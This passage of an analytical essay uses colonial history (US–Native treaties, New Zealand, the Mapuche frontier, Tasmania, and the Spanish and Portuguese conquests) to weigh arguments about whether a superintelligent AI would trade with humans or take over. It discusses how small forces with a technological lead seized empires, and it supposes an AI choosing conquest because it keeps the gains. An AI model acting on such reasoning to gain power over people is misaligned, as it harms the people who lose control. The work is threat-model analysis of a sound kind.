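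They don't count on people being dangerous either, because they think a superintelligence would win any fight. The book compares people to the Aztecs, who could not have foreseen Spanish guns. Smallpox and Cortés's Native allies did far more damage than guns, but the Aztecs could hardly have foreseen smallpox either. The comparison is a reason to doubt that people could list all the ways they might lose. It is weaker evidence about what the winner would want afterwards, since the Spanish put the surviving Aztecs to work.

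### Where people differ from horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human workers would become obsolete, as horses had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee replied in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. They added that people often want a human waiter, coach or therapist and would keep paying for one. But they accepted that human labour as a whole might still become much less important.

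A person whose wages fall to nothing may still own a house, a pension and shares in the companies that build the machines. A horse without work had no savings and lived only if somebody chose to feed it. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people own the AIs and will spend some of the gains on things other people make. That spending could support human jobs even if AIs had no use for human work.

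But many people own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of a society generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. They suggest that voters could share out the income from robots, as Alaskans did with oil money through a public fund that voters approved by two to one. In 2014 the fund paid each eligible resident $1,884. Voters could also limit how much land and energy AI uses. Noah Smith defends comparative advantage in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, but he thinks the real economic danger is that AI will take too much of both, and he favours legal limits on data centres.

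These are good answers to Leontief, who was writing about jobs in a society that people still governed, but they are much less effective against Yudkowsky and Soares. Shares and votes are worth something only if whoever holds power respects them, and a superintelligence that could safely ignore them might do so. The ability to revolt is different because it makes mistreating people riskier. But it protects people only while they are dangerous, which fits the pessimists' rule.

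Unlike horses, people can also bargain before they become weak. AI companies need customers, workers, electricity and permission to build, so the public could now demand a lasting share of the proceeds from AI. Pessimists would doubt that anyone would keep paying once people had nothing left to withhold.

### What history should look like if they are right

Barnett and colleagues' title accuses the pessimists of telling stories that no evidence could refute. The colonial part of their case does make a prediction. A weaker people's terms should get worse when it loses its usefulness or its power to do harm. "Terms" here covers the prices it gets, the land it keeps, the gifts or tribute that change hands, and its standing in the stronger side's courts. If both of these conditions matter, there are four situations to look for:

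| | The stronger side wants its work or goods | The stronger side does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly to attack** | Trade, treaties and gifts | A wary peace, or payment to stay away |
| **Cheap to attack** | Tribute or forced labour | Loss of land, expulsion or death |

If a people's terms worsened soon after its main export lost value or it lost an important ally, that would support the pessimists. If a strong power attacked a people that was still useful and dangerous, the cause was probably something else, such as fear, miscalculation or religious zeal. The best evidence for Assadi would be peoples who kept their property for generations despite being neither useful nor dangerous.

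Such cases are hard to find, partly because epidemics killed workers and warriors together, so many peoples lost their usefulness and their strength at the same time. India's princes come fairly close. They agreed to join India after the British left in 1947, and the new constitution guaranteed them annual payments in return. Within a few years they had no armies, and the government did not need them to run their old territories. Parliament abolished the payments in 1971, which the pessimists can cite as evidence. But many of the princes kept large private fortunes, subject to the same kinds of taxes and land reforms as those of other rich Indians, and Assadi can point to that.

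## When trade gave way to dispossession

The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native nations and fought many of the same nations, so its records can show when treaty-making gave way to fighting. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Anderson and McChesney used those records to ask why relations that began fairly peacefully became so violent.

In The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, Shawn Regan, a researcher on property and the environment, treats a quarrel over land as a choice between buying it and fighting for it. He explains that better weapons and anything else that makes fighting easier make war more likely, while easier negotiation makes a sale more likely. Clear land rights make negotiation easier because the buyer knows whom to pay. Regan says that farming nations in the East had boundaries their neighbours respected, while nations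 on the Plains followed the bison and found it harder to enforce a claim.

According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and after the Civil War battles increased sharply and treaties stopped. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, a short summary of the article, puts the end of the peaceful period a little earlier, at about 1830.

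Anderson and McChesney put much of the blame on the standing army. Settlers who wanted Native land once had to fight for it themselves or rely on the local militia, whose members had farms and shops to get back to. A professional army fought for them, and taxpayers elsewhere paid for it. It also employed people who benefited from war. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, quotes Anderson's later argument that fighting advanced officers' careers and increased the budgets of the bureaucrats behind them.

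### How somebody else's army turns a purchase into a seizure

Suppose a piece of land is worth $1,000 to both the settlers and the nation living on it, and both sides think the settlers have an 80% chance of winning a war. The war would cost the settlers $400 and the nation $100. An agreement would cost the settlers $200 on top of the price, because they would have to hold councils, survey the land and get every band to consent.

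| | Settlers pay for their war | Taxpayers pay most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the war to the settlers | $400 | $50 |
| What the settlers expect to gain by fighting | $400 | $750 |
| The most they would pay for the land | $400 | $50 |
| The least the nation would accept | $100 | $100 |
| Result | Sale | War |

If it fights, the nation has a 20% chance of keeping land worth $1,000 and spends $100, so it will sell for anything over $100. Settlers who pay for their own war will offer up to $400. Both sides prefer any price between $100 and $400 to fighting, and these prices are called the bargaining range. Once taxpayers cover all but $50 of the settlers' costs, the settlers won't offer more than $50, and the range disappears. War still costs everyone together $500, compared with $200 for an agreement, but the settlers who choose war now pay only $50 of its cost.

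If negotiating were free, the army would not cause a war in this example. The settlers would pay up to $600 without the army's help and up to $250 with it, and the nation would accept anything over $100 either way. So the first effect of a subsidized army may be a lower price, which would not appear in a count of battles.

In a 1792 letter quoted in Carlos, Feir and Redish's *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, Thomas Jefferson complained that a war to please a few intruders on Indian land would cost other Americans a thousand times the value of the settlements. He preferred to send troops against the intruders. The U.S. government was poor, had almost no army, and feared that Native nations would side with a European power. By 1790, Carlos and colleagues say, it had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it.

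The squatters could vote, however. In 1807 Congress authorized the army to evict them, but the government rarely did so. From 1830 Congress instead gave squatters the first right to buy the land they had occupied.

### What the count of battles leaves out

The standing army may be too simple an explanation. Reason's account dates its rise to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and the Independent Institute dates it to 1865. But before either date, federal soldiers were already fighting the Seminoles in Florida from 1835, and they marched the Cherokee out of Georgia in 1838. The end of treaties also had a legal cause. The House of Representatives resented paying for treaties that only the Senate could approve, and Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. The government went on acquiring Native land by statute and presidential order, so the absence of treaties after that year doesn't mean all bargaining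 had ended.

Meanwhile the settler population had grown from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Carlos and colleagues find that even thin settlement in a neighbouring county made a Native nation more likely to cede its land. When the government pressed Michigan's Native communities to move west, only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. Carlos and colleagues suggest that the others managed to stay because fewer settlers wanted land there than in places like Georgia.

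Two newer studies find little sign that the army was the main cause. *European Recessions and Native American Conflict* (Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier, 2022) examines fighting between the army and Native nations from 1869 to 1890. Immigration driven by European recessions, combined with railway access, raised the chance of a conflict by about 46%, while the size of the army made no significant difference. Because the army had already expanded before 1869, this result is only weak evidence about the effect of the expansion itself.

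The other study, *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier* (Allen, Anderson and Diao 2026; this is Warren Anderson, not Terry), is harder to answer. It uses data on violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Deaths were concentrated in California and the Southwest between 1840 and 1870. Small groups of settlers caused most of the conflicts, in counties where the government had little presence, and the killing stopped when government institutions arrived. Fewer people died where the tribe was militarily strong and had a clear hierarchy.

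California supports part of each account. In 1851 more than 100 Native nations there signed 18 treaties giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost the land without payment. Senator John Weller said that miners would invade the reservations as soon as it paid to dig there and that the whole US Army could not expel them. He was describing a government too weak to restrain its citizens. But the historian Benjamin Madley has shown that the state also paid volunteer companies to attack Native people and that Congress reimbursed much of the expense. This funding let the attackers pass on the cost of their war without a standing army.

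### Sales made under threat

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object to treating raiding and trading as alternatives, because Americans often used violence to get a better price. In their model, the settlers first decide how much violence to use, which includes making threats and settling in ways that drive off game or spread disease. The Native nation then decides how hard to resist. Finally, the settlers make an offer, and if the nation refuses it, there is a war. The settlers use violence before the offer to pay less for the land, even when it changes hands without a war.

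Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, similarly found from the treaties themselves that the government used its military superiority to pay less. Agreements could also fail after they were signed. In 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million, about six cents an acre. The Independent Institute says the government then failed to pay as promised. After a crop failure in 1862 the Santee went to war, and the government hanged 38 of them.

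So Native nations were still losing land in the decades with many treaties and few battles. Carlos and colleagues list 1,855 present-day counties where a nation first ceded land to the United States between 1790 and 1871. In 65% of them, the first cession took place by the end of the 1830s, before the Mexican War. Western counties are bigger, so the share of the area was smaller. Anderson and McChesney may be right that buying was the normal way to acquire land until that war.

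### New Zealand, 1840 to 1872

In 1840 about 80,000 Māori and some 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand. The Europeans bought food, flax and timber from Māori and depended on their goodwill. On 6 February that year about 40 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown, and roughly 500 had signed by September. In the English text the chiefs gave up sovereignty, but nearly all of them signed the Māori text, which gave the Crown *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and promised the chiefs *tino rangatiratanga*, full authority over their lands, villages and treasured possessions. The Crown also claimed the sole right to buy any land they wished to sell.

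Māori trade flourished for another fifteen years. Tribes supplied Auckland with food and shipped wheat and potatoes to Australia. William Swainson, a former attorney general of the colony, wrote that in 1857 about 8,000 people around the Bay of Plenty, Taupō and Rotorua had some 3,000 acres of wheat, four water mills, 96 ploughs and 43 small trading vessels. They had adopted the newcomers' technology and were profiting from it, as an optimist would hope.

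Māori got much worse prices for land. Between 1844 and 1864 the Crown bought 34.5 million acres of the South Island from Ngāi Tahu, a tribe of only a few thousand people. It paid £14,750, or about a tenth of a penny an acre. The Crown had also promised to reserve land for the tribe but set aside far less than they expected, and the two sides fought no war over the sales or the reserves.

Most Māori lived in the North Island, where they still held about three-quarters of the land in 1860. By 1858 New Zealand had about 59,000 settlers and 56,000 Māori. That year several tribes chose a king, Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, partly to stop further land sales. In 1860 the governor tried to complete a purchase at Waitara, in Taranaki, from a minor chief, although the senior chief, Wiremu Kīngi, refused to sell. Troops moved in and fighting began. In July 1863 a new governor, George Grey, invaded the Waikato,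 the heart of the king's territory. Grey said he was forestalling an attack on Auckland, but the historian James Belich and others think he mainly wanted to destroy the king's independence.

The colony then confiscated more than 3 million acres, including land owned by people who had not fought. It planned to settle soldiers and colonists there and sell some of the land to help pay for the war.

The settlers' numbers grew first, while Māori were still useful trading partners. Settlers were already pressing Māori to sell land in the mid-1850s, before a sharp fall in wheat prices in 1856 hurt Māori trade. Lost usefulness may have contributed to dispossession, but it didn't start the pressure for land. Māori were also still dangerous in April 1864, when about 230 defenders at Gate Pā repelled some 1,700 British troops.

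The attack on people who were both useful and dangerous fits Anderson and McChesney's point about costs better than it fits the pessimists' rule. Britain had about 10,000 regular soldiers in the colony in 1864, and British taxpayers paid most of the bill, while the colonists expected to get the land. The British government grew tired of this arrangement and withdrew its last regiment in 1870. Once the colonists had to pay for their own wars, they became much more cautious. Their forces fought on in smaller campaigns until 1872 but left the king's remaining territory alone. It stayed closed to settlers until the 1880s, when the colony's government negotiated to build a railway through it.

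Colonists kept acquiring Māori land. From 1865 a new court turned tribal ownership into titles held by named individuals, whom buyers could approach one at a time. By about 1910 Māori held only around a quarter of the North Island. They had lost more land through sales than through confiscation.

The speed with which settlers became a majority may be the most useful part of this case for thinking about AI. They went from about 2% of the population to more than half in eighteen years, even though they had to come by ship or be born there. Developers can copy an AI in minutes if they have the chips to run it. A bargain made while AIs are few might therefore come under strain much sooner than the Treaty of Waitangi did.

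### The Mapuche frontier, 1641 to 1883

The Mapuche of southern Chile held a frontier against a stronger neighbour for more than two centuries. In 1598 they killed the Spanish governor, and within a few years Spain lost its seven towns south of the Biobío River. At a parley at Quilín in January 1641, Spain accepted the river as the boundary. The Mapuche agreed to return captives and to side with Spain against foreign enemies, of whom Spain feared the Dutch most.

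War sometimes interrupted the peace. Spain had kept a standing army on the frontier since the early 1600s, funded mostly by the treasury in Peru. In 1608 the Crown also made it legal to enslave Mapuche rebels. Here, too, officers could profit from wars they started, because they could sell their captives while the government paid for the soldiers. The officers' slave raids helped provoke a major uprising in 1655.

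The Crown banned the enslavement of the Mapuche in 1674, and trade gradually became more important than raiding. The Mapuche sold ponchos, horses and cattle, and bought iron, wine and silver. Spanish officials held regular parleys, where they fed many guests and gave the chiefs presents. The Chilean historian Sergio Villalobos argued that commerce and mixing were more typical of this frontier than war, and critics have accused him of playing down Mapuche resistance. Commerce and resistance were probably both necessary for peace. Spain traded because it had failed to conquer, and once trade was established, both sides stood to lose from a new war.

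After winning independence from Spain, Chile also recognized the Biobío boundary, at a parley at Tapihue in 1825. Land became more valuable around 1850, when the gold rushes in California and Australia created a market for Chilean wheat. Farmers moved south across the river, often getting land through doubtful purchases. Chile's government was also worried because some Mapuche groups had joined revolts against it in 1851 and 1859, and because a French lawyer, Orélie-Antoine de Tounens, proclaimed himself king of the region in 1860.

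In 1861 the officer Cornelio Saavedra proposed occupying the territory in stages, with a line of forts to protect the land behind it for settlers. His troops founded a fort at Angol in 1862 and reached the Malleco River a few years later. The Mapuche fought back, and the advance was slow. It slowed again in 1879, when Chile went to war with Peru and Bolivia. Meanwhile, Argentina's army was conquering the plains across the Andes, where the Mapuche had obtained cattle and found refuge. Experienced Chilean troops with modern rifles returned to the south in 1881 and defeated a last general rising that November. At the start of 1883 the army occupied Villarrica, which the Spanish had lost in 1602.

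The government later gave Mapuche communities about 3,000 land titles covering around half a million hectares, perhaps a twentieth of what they had held before.

The land became more valuable about ten years before the occupation began, while the Mapuche still had cattle and cloth to sell and could still fight. Most of their military decline and the loss of their cattle trade came after Chile had decided to advance. For most of the earlier period, peace had held because attacking them was too hard, as the pessimists would expect. But peace could end without attack becoming any easier, because the land was now worth more.

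Deterrence can weaken even when a people keep the same number of warriors and the same skill at fighting, because a neighbour may find a better use for their land. The Mapuche, for example, could have done little about the price of wheat in San Francisco, which affected how much their land was worth to others.

### Tasmania, 1803 to 1847

Assadi concedes that Tasmania is an exception. He explains it by saying that the gap in technology was enormous and that the British had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. On AXRP he added that the two sides had never been part of the same property system. He is right about the property system, but historians have given good reasons to doubt that negotiation was impossible.

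Several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island when British soldiers and convicts arrived in 1803. The colony was small at first, and the colonists traded a little with them. Seal hunters in the Bass Strait exchanged dogs, flour and tobacco for skins. They also obtained Aboriginal women, some through agreements with their families and many by abduction. This trade mattered little to the colony as a whole. Convicts did most of the colony's work, so colonists hardly needed Aboriginal labour.

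Then sheep farming spread. Between 1817 and 1824 the number of colonists rose from about 2,000 to 12,600. In 1823 alone the government made more than 1,000 grants of land, many of them in the open grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. The fighting that followed, known as the Black War, lasted until the end of 1831 in the settled districts. It killed more than 200 colonists. Estimates of Aboriginal deaths often run from 600 to 900, though many killings probably went unrecorded. (The writer Keith Windschuttle argued in 2002 that colonists had killed only about 120, a figure that most specialists reject.)

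Aboriginal fighters frightened settlers off some farms. Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828. In October 1830 he sent about 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a line to drive the remaining fighters onto a peninsula. The operation caught two people and cost around £30,000, roughly half the colony's yearly budget.

After that failure, talking worked better. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, travelled the island with Aboriginal guides and persuaded the survivors to stop fighting. On the last day of 1831 he met the 26 remaining members of two of the most feared nations, the Oyster Bay and Big River peoples. Only one was a child. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they made an agreement rather than simply surrendering, and that they expected to return to their own country after a time away.

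The government did not let them return. It sent about 200 people in all to Flinders Island, in the Bass Strait, where most died, largely of disease. Only 47 were left when it moved them back to the main island in 1847. Arthur told London that failing to make a treaty at the start had been a fatal error. If Robinson could reach an agreement after years of killing, someone might have reached one earlier, though it is much less clear that the colony would have kept it.

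Assadi told AXRP that the Tasmanians are "basically extinct", which is also wrong, since an Aboriginal Tasmanian community exists today. Many of its members descend from the women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands, and others from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island in the 1830s and recorded songs in her own language around 1900.

In Tasmania, the number of newcomers and the value of the land rose together within about seven years. The Aboriginal people had never been very useful to the colony, so war would not disrupt any profitable trade. The colony responded to the threat they posed with martial law and a bigger force, and made no treaty with them while they were numerous. A threat protects a weaker people only if the stronger side would rather make concessions than escalate, and a colony gaining settlers every year had little reason to concede.

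This fits the pessimists' account better than New Zealand or Chile does. But the gap in technology cannot be the whole explanation, because it was at least as wide in 1803 as in 1824, just before the worst of the fighting began.

### When influence was cheaper than rule

In all three countries, demand for land rose before the weaker people lost whatever usefulness or strength they had. This fits Yudkowsky's point that land can be worth more than the work of the people living on it. Māori farmers, for example, were exporting wheat when settlers decided they wanted the fields instead.

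Settlers do not explain the whole British Empire, because Britain also took over places where few British people wanted to live. The historians John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson proposed another explanation in their 1953 article "The Imperialism of Free Trade", summing up British policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". Informal control could mean a commercial treaty, a loan, a friendly local elite or a visit from a gunboat. It was cheaper than governing, so British officials preferred it and annexed territory only when it failed.

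Gallagher and Robinson pointed out that Britain occupied or annexed New Zealand, Natal, Hong Kong, Sind and the Punjab, among other places, between 1841 and 1851, though historians had thought it was losing interest in empire in the mid-nineteenth century. Over the same period, its trade with Argentina and Brazil grew, though it ruled neither. Gallagher and Robinson argued that Britain's aims were much the same everywhere, and that the difference was whether a local government could keep order and honour its contracts.

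On this account, a strong power can annex a weak one without changing its goals or beliefs. Trade itself may cause the breakdown that leads to annexation, as foreign goods and debts weaken the local rulers who were supposed to protect that trade. The East India Company, the most familiar example of a trader that became a ruler, took over Bengal after its trading privileges had helped bring it into conflict with the province's government.

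D. C. M. Platt, the thesis's best-known early critic, replied that British officials were reluctant to intervene for merchants and that Britain's trade with Latin America in the first half of the century was too small to justify calling the relationship an informal empire. Cain and Hopkins later emphasized bankers and investors in London more than crises abroad. The thesis also becomes very hard to test if "informal control" covers everything from a gunboat to an ordinary loan, because almost any trading partner can then count as part of the empire.

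The thesis helps explain what happened in New Zealand in 1840, when Britain intervened partly because its own subjects were already there, buying land and answering to no authority. It explains much less about the invasion of the Waikato in 1863. By then Britain claimed to rule the whole country, and the war was about whether Māori could govern themselves and refuse to sell land.

Very strong powers often had no wish to govern the people they traded with, which helps the optimists' case about AI. But influence without direct rule depended on weaker governments being able to keep order and honour their agreements. People could similarly lose control to AIs that never set out to rule them, if human courts and governments could no longer keep up with the AIs' business.

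## How much a lead in technology made conquest cheap

The optimists' argument depends on war being expensive. In the earlier land example, the settlers chose war once taxpayers covered all but $50 of their costs. A lead in weapons could also cut the settlers' costs to $50, but by making the war itself cheaper. Together with the nation's $100, the war would then cost the two sides $150, less than the $200 cost of an agreement. Fighting would be the cheaper way to decide who gets the land, at least if deaths are not counted as a cost.

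In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, used three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that a small force with a modest lead can sometimes take over a huge region. He was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. One version of their argument is that China is far more capable than any single person and still can't conquer the world.

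### Three small forces

Most of the figures below come from Kokotajlo. The odds in Peru and at Malacca, a trading city on the Malay Peninsula, come from *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), by the economic historian Philip Hoffman.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Aztec Empire, 1519–1521 | Inca Empire, from 1532 | Indian Ocean ports, from 1506 |
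| **European troops** | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final siege | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| **Opponents** | 80,000–300,000 warriors at the final siege | 5,000–6,000 guards at the first battle | Nearly 20 times his force at Malacca |
| **Local allies** | 80,000–200,000 at the final siege | None at first, some Inca factions later | Some |

Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own capital, Tenochtitlan. Its people rose against the Spaniards in 1520 and drove them out, but they came back with a much larger army of allies. Pizarro told the Inca emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, then ambushed him and gave orders through him for months before killing him. Albuquerque tried to take the ports that controlled the sea trade, so that nobody else could use it, rather than conquer whole empires.

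Albuquerque had not completed this plan by 1513, although Kokotajlo says he had. That year he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and merchants went on shipping spices to Egypt by that route.

Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains the victories. He thinks that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his weapons and then left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He attributes much of the conquerors' success to strategy and diplomacy, which he suspects came from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent most of a century taking ports and building forts around Africa.

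### Whether disease did the work

Barnett objected that the conquest of the Americas was mostly due to disease. Smallpox, measles and other infections from Europe and Asia killed perhaps 90% of the inhabitants, who had no immunity to them. He argued that the invaders' weapons and cunning mattered little in these conditions, because even a poorly armed group could take over a continent if it alone was immune to a plague. He thought the lesson for AI was to worry about engineered pandemics.

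Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, since people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same infections as Europeans. He added that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the Aztecs and Incas far stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards. Correcting for that loss, he said, would change his claim from a small force being able to take a region 10,000 times its size to it being able to take one 1,000 times its size in a time of chaos. He found the corrected claim almost as alarming, because wars and civil wars produce chaos quite often.

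Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command breaks down. If it keeps only a thousandth of its power, an opponent 10,000 times the Spaniards' size is in effect only ten times their size, and their victory is much less surprising. So the underlying disagreement is about whether a society that has lost most of its people can still organise.

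We can't settle that from the conquests themselves, because neither empire had lost 90% of its people when it fell; the population took another century or so to fall that far. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with soldiers sent to arrest Cortés, after he had seized Moctezuma. It killed Moctezuma's successor but also many of Cortés's allies. Hoffman points out that enough Aztec warriors survived that Cortés had to fight for three months to take Tenochtitlan. He also reports doubts that smallpox had reached Peru before Pizarro, though some epidemic had killed the previous emperor and helped start a civil war. He blames much of the later population decline on the conquest, because war and forced labour separated families and left people with fewer children.

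Both empires could still organise, and in 1536, four years after Atahualpa's capture, the Incas besieged Cuzco with more than 100,000 men. Pizarro's plan depended on the Inca chain of command, because Atahualpa was a valuable hostage only if officials across the empire still obeyed him. They did, and delivered 13 tons of silver and more than six tons of gold for his ransom. The Spanish later ruled through the same kind of hierarchy. In the 1570s, Native people in Spanish America still outnumbered people of Spanish ancestry by at least fifty to one.

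Barnett is right that disease helped the Spanish. It left the Aztecs with an inexperienced ruler during the siege, and when it killed allied leaders, Cortés could replace them with men loyal to him. Kokotajlo once limited his essay's conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he removed that caveat after reading three histories of the conquests. The caveat seems worth keeping, since Pizarro arrived just as a civil war was ending and Cortés found an empire that many of its subjects and neighbours resented.

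### The armies that joined Cortés

Hoffman counts 904 Europeans and about 75,000 Native allies on Cortés's side in the final campaign against the Aztecs, which makes the Europeans little more than 1% of the army. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the historian Matthew Restall includes the story that Cortés toppled the Aztecs with only 500 Spaniards in his book on seven myths of the Spanish conquest.

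Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought him when he first arrived, and their leaders then disagreed about joining him. According to University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*, two of the rulers favoured an alliance. The commander of the warriors, who was the son of one of these two, opposed it but still led 10,000 men into Tenochtitlan in 1521.

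Carballo thinks the allies expected a different outcome because a victorious city in central Mexico usually taxed the cities it defeated and let them run their own politics and religion. Spain wanted direct control. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, partly by reminding the Spanish king of its loyalty, but most of Cortés's other allies fared worse.

This makes the Spaniards look less like masterminds. Rivalries within Mexico explain much of what Kokotajlo credits to Spanish diplomacy, and some of the evidence for the Spaniards' brilliance comes from the Spaniards themselves. According to Kirkus Reviews' description of a later book by Restall, most of the story of Moctezuma's meek submission comes from a letter Cortés wrote to the king of Spain. Cortés had disobeyed his superiors and needed the king's approval, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate.

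Hoffman accepts that the allies were crucial but thinks they joined because of Spanish technology. Tlaxcala had never been able to take Tenochtitlan, an island city that an army could reach only along narrow causeways. Cortés had thirteen small armed galleys built some fifty miles away, and porters carried them to the lake in pieces. The galleys defeated the Aztec canoes and cut off the city's food. Hoffman concludes that Spanish technology and Native numbers complemented each other. The Spaniards' failure to hold the city in 1520 without a large allied army supports him. It makes little sense to assign each a share of the victory.

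### How large the lead was in Asia

The Indian Ocean is a better test of Kokotajlo's claim, because disease gave the Portuguese no advantage there and many of their enemies had cannon. Historians disagree about how large a military lead Europeans had in Asia. Many attribute European empires to a "military revolution" within Europe. Kinkel (2019) summarises this theory in a review of J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*. It holds that between 1450 and 1750, guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers to field larger and better-trained armies, which they built bureaucracies to manage.

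Sharman, a political scientist, rejects this explanation in the book and in an article, *Myths of military revolution*. He argues that Europeans rarely took their huge armies and massed musketeers overseas, and that most expeditions were tiny. He finds that Europeans had little military edge in Asia or Africa before the nineteenth century. They expanded by winning local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states such as Mughal India, whose rulers could bar them from trading.

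Hoffman replies to this kind of argument that Europeans already controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, when industrialization had barely begun. He thinks they had pulled ahead by fighting each other. In his model, two rulers can compete for a prize worth *P*. Each pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and navy, and then a political cost for every unit of resources raised, which is *c₁* for one ruler and *c₂* for the other, with *c₂* at least as high. Both go to war only if

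*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c₂*/*c₁*)².

If the two rulers' political costs are equal, the prize must be worth at least four times the fixed cost for both to fight. If one ruler's political costs are three times the other's, the prize must be worth at least sixteen times the fixed cost, or that ruler stays out and nobody fights. When they fight, they use a total of *P*/(*c₁* + *c₂*) in resources, and each unit gives them another chance to discover a better way of fighting. So military technology should improve fastest where evenly matched rulers fight over valuable prizes and can raise money easily. Hoffman thinks this describes Europe much better than China, which was usually far bigger than its neighbours. In the 1780s Britain spent 12% of its national income on war and France 7%, well over twice as much as China by his estimate.

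Sharman and Hoffman disagree less than they first appear to. Hoffman counts ships, forts, pikes, discipline and supply as part of gunpowder technology, while Sharman mainly disputes the importance of guns and big armies. Hoffman's 35% also includes Europe itself (8% of the world's land) and large parts of the Americas and Siberia, so it is weak evidence of who could beat whom in India or China.

In Asia, the Europeans' advantage was mostly at sea and in defending forts. Albuquerque took Malacca in 1511, and in 1568 its fort held out against a force ten times the size of the garrison and its allies. But the Portuguese ruled little of the Asian mainland beyond their ports. Britain began conquering large parts of India about 250 years after Albuquerque, using many Indian soldiers and a great deal of Indian money. By the 1790s the East India Company had more revenue than any other power in India.

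This weakens Kokotajlo's first reply to Barnett. Albuquerque's campaign was the only one of the three that disease did not help, and it took the least territory. Kokotajlo says that Malacca was itself a state, with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had, so anyone counting troops would still have predicted the wrong winner. That is a fair answer, but taking a harbour that ships can supply is much easier than taking an empire.

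The lead in the Americas may also have been larger than he allows. The military historian Bret Devereaux argues that Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in weapons, though often not in other technologies. Europeans had long used horses, steel and disciplined blocks of pikemen, all of which were unknown in Mexico, and he thinks a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages as the Spanish. If Devereaux is right, a very large military lead helped the Spanish conquer two empires, while Europeans with a modest lead elsewhere took some ports.

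### Which countries escaped

In *Who was colonized and when?*, Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016) compared non-European countries that Western Europeans colonized with those they did not. They found that societies with longer histories of farming and statehood, and more advanced technology in 1500, were less likely to become colonies, and that those that did tended to be colonized later.

The working-paper version, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (2012), covers 111 countries, 92 of which became colonies. Its technology index includes writing, ploughs, firearms and steel. The models also account for sailing and overland distance from Europe, latitude, and how well the climate suits malaria. One set of models estimates the odds that a country became a colony, and another estimates when colonization happened.

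| | Technology in 1500 (0 to 1) | History of statehood (0 to 1) | Years since farming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonized before 1842 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 3,100 |
| Colonized in 1842 or later | 0.41 | 0.30 | 4,100 |
| Never colonized | 0.64 | 0.57 | 7,000 |

With geography and malaria held constant, each extra thousand years of farming cut the odds of colonization by about 30%. If a country at the bottom of the technology index would have become a colony in 1600, having the highest score in the sample would have delayed that by nearly 200 years. The three measures of early development alone explain about a quarter of the variation in which countries became colonies and just over a fifth of the variation in when they did. Adding geography and malaria raises both figures to around half.

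These results bear on the disease debate because Ertan and colleagues also ran the models on Asia and Africa alone, where Europeans lacked the immunity advantage they had in the Americas. Early development still helped predict which countries escaped colonization. It was much worse at predicting when countries there were colonized, explaining only about 7% of the variation.

The study can't show that weapons made the difference, since places with long histories of farming also tended to have more people and stronger governments. "Never colonized" also means only that Western Europe never colonized the country. The 19 countries with that label include seven that Russia ruled, along with Korea and Taiwan, which Japan ruled. The results were similar when the former Soviet countries were excluded.

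The Aztecs and Incas had strong states, but that was not enough to protect them. Because they lacked comparable weapons, the Spaniards could seize the top of the hierarchy and use the rest of it. Hoffman notes that Europeans had a much harder time with less hierarchical peoples, such as the nations of the Great Plains, who adopted some European technology and fought on into the nineteenth century.

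### Winning a war and profiting from it

Conquest was profitable for some of the conquerors. Hoffman calculates that Pizarro and his men gained more from their victory over Atahualpa than they would have earned in 250 years as labourers in Spain. But other expeditions ended in disaster. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Any estimate of the expected return from conquest has to include expeditions like his as well as Pizarro's.

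It is harder to say whether conquest made the societies that sent these men richer. Daudin (2016), reviewing Hoffman's book, stresses that Hoffman does not argue that war and empire enriched Europe. Kokotajlo's cases also don't show what Spain would have earned by trading with the Incas for their silver, which is the comparison the optimists care about. But Pizarro had reason to choose conquest if it was better than trade for him, even if trade would have been better for Spain or Peru. An AI or a company that expected to keep the gains and leave most of the losses to others could make the same choice.

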